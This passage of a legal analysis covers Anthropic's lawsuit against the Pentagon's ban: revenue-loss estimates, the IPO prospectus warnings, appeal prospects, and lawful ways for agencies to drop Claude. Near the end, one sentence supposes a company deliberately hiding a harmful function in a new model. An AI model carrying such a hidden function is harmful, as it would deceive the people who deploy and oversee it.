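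At an early hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Mongan, told Lin that hundreds of millions to billions of dollars were at stake, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Mongan asked the government to promise not to retaliate further before the next hearing. Harlow replied that he was "not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue." Lin moved the hearing forward from 3 April to 24 March.

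By summer, Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers if the measures stood in full, according to the August opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin cited the same declaration for this estimate and the multibillion-dollar one, so Rao probably made both. Lin's summary did not include the amount of Anthropic's defense-related revenue, so the percentages are hard to convert into dollars.

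#### What customers actually did

Lin drew the customer evidence mainly from another Anthropic declaration. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted the company and expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt." These were inquiries rather than cancellations, and Lin did not say how many of these customers left. Investors raised similar concerns.

The clearest loss came from the partner that switched models for its Food and Drug Administration work, although Lin did not say how much of the partner's multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic depended on that work. The switch suggests that the damage went beyond the defense industry, but a contract of this size is a very small part of a multibillion-dollar forecast.

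The government did not rebut Anthropic's revenue estimate or dispute that, before the March injunction, many defense contractors were looking to stop relying on Claude. It pointed instead to the company's growth.

That growth does not disprove Rao's forecast, because the full set of measures was in force for only about five weeks. The forecast is also unconfirmed, because customers tend to ask many questions in the first weeks of a crisis, and some might have stayed even without an injunction.

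In April, the D.C. Circuit described the financial risk as "relatively contained," which does not necessarily conflict with Rao's figures. The judges were considering only the section 4713 designation, and Lin had already blocked the boycott. The harm left for them to consider was probably closer to Rao's estimate for Pentagon work than to the multibillion-dollar total.

The August ruling therefore protected Anthropic mainly against the larger loss. It could not protect the Pentagon-related revenue that section 4713 put at risk, and Anthropic has probably lost some of it.

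### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public provides an outside check on these claims. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before such a sale, became public on 26 October, though Reuters had seen the prospectus by early October. *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), the Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, says that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

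Government contracts account for less than $100 million of every $10 billion in Anthropic's revenue. Losing all of them would not by itself cost the company billions, so the forecast multibillion-dollar loss would have to come largely from other customers.

However, the figure does not measure everything the ban threatened. It covers contracts with agencies, so it probably leaves out what defense contractors pay for their own use of Claude and much of what Anthropic earns when companies such as Palantir build Claude into products for the military. The figure was also low partly because civilian agencies could get Claude for $1.

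The prospectus did warn that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the President's order and the supply chain designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

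Companies routinely list such risks, partly because investors can sue over dangers that a prospectus leaves out. The SpaceX filing, for example, described relations with federal agencies as critical to the company's business and warned that worse relations could hurt it. Anthropic, by contrast, warned that a customer providing less than 1% of its revenue could drive away other customers.

The wording is also more cautious than Rao's testimony. "May experience" describes a possible loss, and the Reuters account gives no dollar amount. If the dispute had already cost Anthropic several billion dollars, the company would probably have had to tell investors so directly. The cautious wording could mean that the court orders prevented most of the predicted damage or that Rao's estimate was too high.

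Anthropic's filing warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, according to Nolan. That is plausible even after the August victory, because a company choosing an AI supplier may care less about which statute a court upheld than about whether the administration will keep attacking Anthropic.

In the filing, Anthropic linked this risk to its views as well as its contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company thought its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." Anthropic also cited the June export restrictions on two of its models and said the government might take similar action again.

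## Could the relief be overturned or avoided?

The relief was apparently still in force in early December 2026. No appeal of the August ruling is publicly known, and the government's time to file one had probably run out by then. If the government did appeal, its best argument would be about retaliation, because the D.C. Circuit has already accepted the government's explanation of why Hegseth excluded Anthropic. But the government can stop buying from Anthropic without overturning the ruling, because Lin left it several lawful ways to do so.

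### The appeal from the March order

The government's first appeal, No. 26-2011 in the Ninth Circuit, was never argued. The Justice Department had until 30 April to explain why Lin's March order was wrong, according to Associated Press' *Trump admin appeals ruling that blocked action in Anthropic dispute* (2026). On 22 April, the government instead asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the court agreed five days later. Lin refused to halt her case, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), so she reached a final judgment before any appeals court had reviewed her reasoning.

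The Ninth Circuit gave the government 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case ended to file a motion about what should happen next, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Counted from the September decision, that period ended on 16 October. But because Anthropic asked for rehearing on 13 October, the government could argue that the period had not started.

This appeal probably no longer matters much, because it concerns an order that lasted only until the lawsuit ended. Appeals courts normally dismiss such an appeal as moot once a permanent injunction replaces the temporary one. To challenge the August ruling, the government needed to file a new notice of appeal.

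### The deadline for appealing the August ruling

In lawsuits involving the federal government, the losing side has 60 days to appeal, which gave the government until 26 October. The day after the ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The Clearinghouse's summary of 19 October does not mention an appeal, but the government often decides late because the Solicitor General must approve its appeals. If the government had a good reason for missing the deadline, it had until 25 November to ask Lin for more time.

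No stay is known either. To get one from the Ninth Circuit, the government would have to show that it would probably win and that the injunction would cause it irreparable harm in the meantime. Irreparable harm would be hard to show, since the government had complied with similar restrictions for months without identifying any harm.

If the deadline has passed, the government can still ask Lin to change the injunction, but only if the facts or the law have changed significantly. It might succeed if, for example, Congress rewrote section 3252 to cover "any person" instead of an "adversary." It could not use the request to repeat arguments it should have made on appeal.

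### What an appeal would turn on

The Ninth Circuit would decide the legal questions without deferring to Lin, but it would give her more leeway on the wording and scope of the injunction.

#### Buyer or regulator

The government's best argument is that the Presidential Directive told agencies what to stop buying, which is a decision any large customer can make. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court recognized the government's broad freedom to choose its suppliers. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Riley's American Heritage Farms v. Elsasser* (2022) also supports the government. The court applied the more lenient *Pickering* test to a school district that had stopped sending field trips to a farm because of its owner's tweets, even though the district had refused all future business.

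Thayer made a similar point in August, although he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

Anthropic's best response is to point to the contractor boycott, because an ordinary customer does not tell its suppliers who else they can do business with. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a First Amendment claim against a New York official accused of pressing insurers to cut ties with the gun rights group. Hegseth's post put similar pressure on defense contractors.

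The government would therefore do better if the judges considered the boycott separately from each agency's decision to stop using Claude. But Lin noted that the government had conceded that the actions must be viewed as a whole, and it would have to explain that concession away. She also held that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* anyway. The government would need to show that its interests justified the ban even at agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has no military role.

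#### The same decision without the public statements

The government has to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Its best evidence is Hegseth's warning of 24 February. Amodei's public refusal came two days later, so it cannot have caused the warning. After Anthropic refused the terms, Hegseth and Trump did almost exactly what Hegseth had threatened.

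Anthropic would answer that Amodei had published his January essay and spoken to the *New York Times* by then. It would also point to Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had increased.

The government may have a better argument about procedure. A judge deciding a summary judgment motion must draw reasonable inferences in favor of the side opposing it. Lin arguably chose between competing inferences when she wrote that "strong-arm" in the two posts was "best read" as referring to public pressure. An appeals court might think a question about motive needed a trial. Anthropic would reply that the burden of proof was on the government, and Lin's opinion cites no testimony from Trump or Hegseth about what they would otherwise have done.

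If the government won on this point, the likely result would be a trial. Anthropic could ask for another preliminary injunction while it waited.

#### *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*

Unlike the D.C. Circuit's decision, this 2026 decision binds later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit. The unions lost their retaliation claim because the court found that the President would have issued the executive order even without the alleged hostility toward them. Hostile remarks about a critic are therefore not enough to win such a claim when the government had a legitimate security reason and would have acted on it anyway.

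The decision helps least in defending the Presidential Directive, because Trump put his insults in the order itself rather than in separate talking points, and he applied the order to agencies with no national security work.

It could help more with the section 3252 designation. The formal letter to Anthropic used statutory language, so the government could compare the two posts to the talking points. Michael's memorandum is again the difficulty, because its complaints about Anthropic's public statements were part of the official justification.

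#### How much weight the D.C. Circuit's decision carries

The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, but it would take the September decision seriously. The decision helps the government more on some issues than on others. It gives the government little help on whether Anthropic is an "adversary" under section 3252, because the majority interpreted a different statute and did not dispute Lin's conclusion.

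The D.C. Circuit's decision is most persuasive on motive. The court reviewed a designation that Hegseth signed on the same day, based largely on the same memorandum, and found that he had acted because of the contract dispute. The Ninth Circuit would need a reason to disagree, and might find one in the broader scope of the actions Lin reviewed.

The government could even argue that Anthropic cannot relitigate motive, since it lost on that issue in Washington. That argument would be hard to win, because the two courts reviewed different actions and Anthropic had already won before Judge Lin. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, it would ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment, and the government would lose most of its benefit from the ruling.

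Defeating the retaliation claim would not end the injunction, because Lin also based it on due process. On that claim, the government could cite the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012). The court held that officials had given an Oregon charity inadequate notice of why they had frozen its assets, but that the error was harmless because better notice would not have changed the result. The government could argue that any error here was also harmless, since Hegseth heard Anthropic's objections to the section 4713 designation and rejected them in June. Anthropic would reply that by then he was defending a decision he had already made.

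#### Whether a post can be a final agency action

The government has almost conceded that Hegseth's decision was complete, the first requirement for final agency action under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). It wrote in its brief that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action."

The government's best argument is on the second requirement, legal consequences. Hegseth had no power to impose the boycott, and the government says legal consequences followed only from the formal designation of 3 March. On this view, a contractor that ignored the post would not have broken the law.

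Anthropic can rely on *San Francisco Herring Association v. Department of the Interior* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed fishermen to challenge National Park Service orders to stop fishing. The court emphasized that nobody had suggested compliance was optional, and Hegseth's wording left contractors no choice either. The informal medium does not by itself prevent review, since the D.C. Circuit in *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003) reviewed a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in a press release.

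Anthropic has the better argument on whether the post was final, but the question has little effect on the relief. If the post was not final, Lin could not vacate the boycott under the APA, but she could still enjoin it under the Constitution. The government does not claim that the boycott was lawful.

#### Whether the injunction is too broad

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction may not be broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. This limit probably does not help the government much, because Lin's injunction protects only Anthropic.

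The government could make a better case for individual agencies. Veterans Affairs, for example, had only suspended access to Claude pending guidance, and the government could argue that a temporary suspension does not justify a permanent order. Anthropic would answer that Veterans Affairs acted on a presidential post that is still addressed to the department.

The government could also argue that the ban on "giving effect to" the directives is unclear when an agency has several reasons for dropping Claude. If the judges agreed, they would more likely narrow the wording than remove the injunction. They might also state that the injunction does not affect the section 4713 designation.

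### Lawful ways to stop using Anthropic

Agencies have three main ways to stop doing business with Anthropic without first winning an appeal. In each case, the agency's reason matters as much as its procedure. Judges generally hold officials in contempt only when an order clearly forbade what they did, so an agency with a plausible independent reason would be hard to hold in contempt. Anthropic could still bring a new lawsuit if the agency had retaliated against it for something else.

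#### Ending or declining a contract

The government can terminate most federal contracts for its convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The agency then pays for completed work and some of the costs of stopping. It can also let a contract expire or choose another bidder.

The August ruling lets the government make these ordinary decisions without a hearing, but the reason must be something other than the February directives or Anthropic's protected speech. For example, the Pentagon could decline a new contract because Anthropic would not accept the "any lawful use" clause, as long as that was the real reason.

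An agency would breach the injunction if it ended a contract because the President had told it to in February. It would still be in breach if officials had written a new justification to hide that reason. The Pentagon would also breach the injunction if it told a contractor to stop using Claude in the contractor's private business, because that would bring back the boycott.

#### Suspension or debarment

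Debarment is the closest lawful equivalent to Trump's government-wide ban. Under federal purchasing rules, one agency's debarment normally excludes a company from new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. Agencies may debar a company to protect the government, but not as punishment.

Before debarring a company, the agency must send a notice giving its reasons, and the company normally has 30 days to respond. If the response raises a real dispute about important facts, the company can usually present evidence and question witnesses at a hearing. Suspension is faster because it takes effect before the company can respond, but it is temporary and requires adequate evidence and an immediate need to protect the government.

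An agency would need evidence that Anthropic was not a responsible contractor, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract. Refusing a proposed term before signing is not a breach, and neither is criticizing the government. Michael's complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military operation would not be enough unless the company had also failed to do what its contract required.

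A company normally becomes ineligible for new contracts as soon as an agency proposes to debar it, before it can respond. Under Lin's due process ruling, an agency without an urgent reason should probably ask Anthropic to respond before even proposing debarment. If the agency started the process to carry out the February posts, it would breach the injunction even if it followed the debarment rules.

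Even a lawful debarment would not bring back the boycott. It would restrict many subcontracts on government work, but contractors could still use Claude in their private business.

#### A new section 3252 designation

Lin's remand lets the Pentagon consider designating Anthropic again. It would have to take the steps Lin found missing: a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, a reasoned finding on less intrusive measures, and a discussion of those measures in its notices to Congress. According to the August opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it would also need to consult procurement officials and obtain a joint recommendation from the officials named in its regulations.

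Lin's due process ruling would also require the Pentagon, except in a real emergency, to show Anthropic the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before designating it.

The Pentagon would need specific evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a system, and getting it would be the hardest part. At the July hearing, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). Under Lin's reading, that argument is not enough, because it applies to Anthropic's competitors too. The case would be very different if, for example, the Pentagon's testers found that the company had deliberately hidden a harmful function in a new model.

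If Hegseth signed the same findings again to carry out his February instruction, he would breach the injunction. He could make a new designation based on new evidence, but Anthropic could challenge it in court. The new designation would still cover only national security systems, so it would add little to the section 4713 designation the Pentagon already has.

Congress may restrict this route further. As of July, a defense bill would have barred the Pentagon from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). If the provision became law, it would protect companies from such designations even if a higher court rejected Lin's reading of section 3252. It would help Anthropic against the Pentagon's current exclusion only if Congress also applied it to section 4713 and to designations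 already in force.
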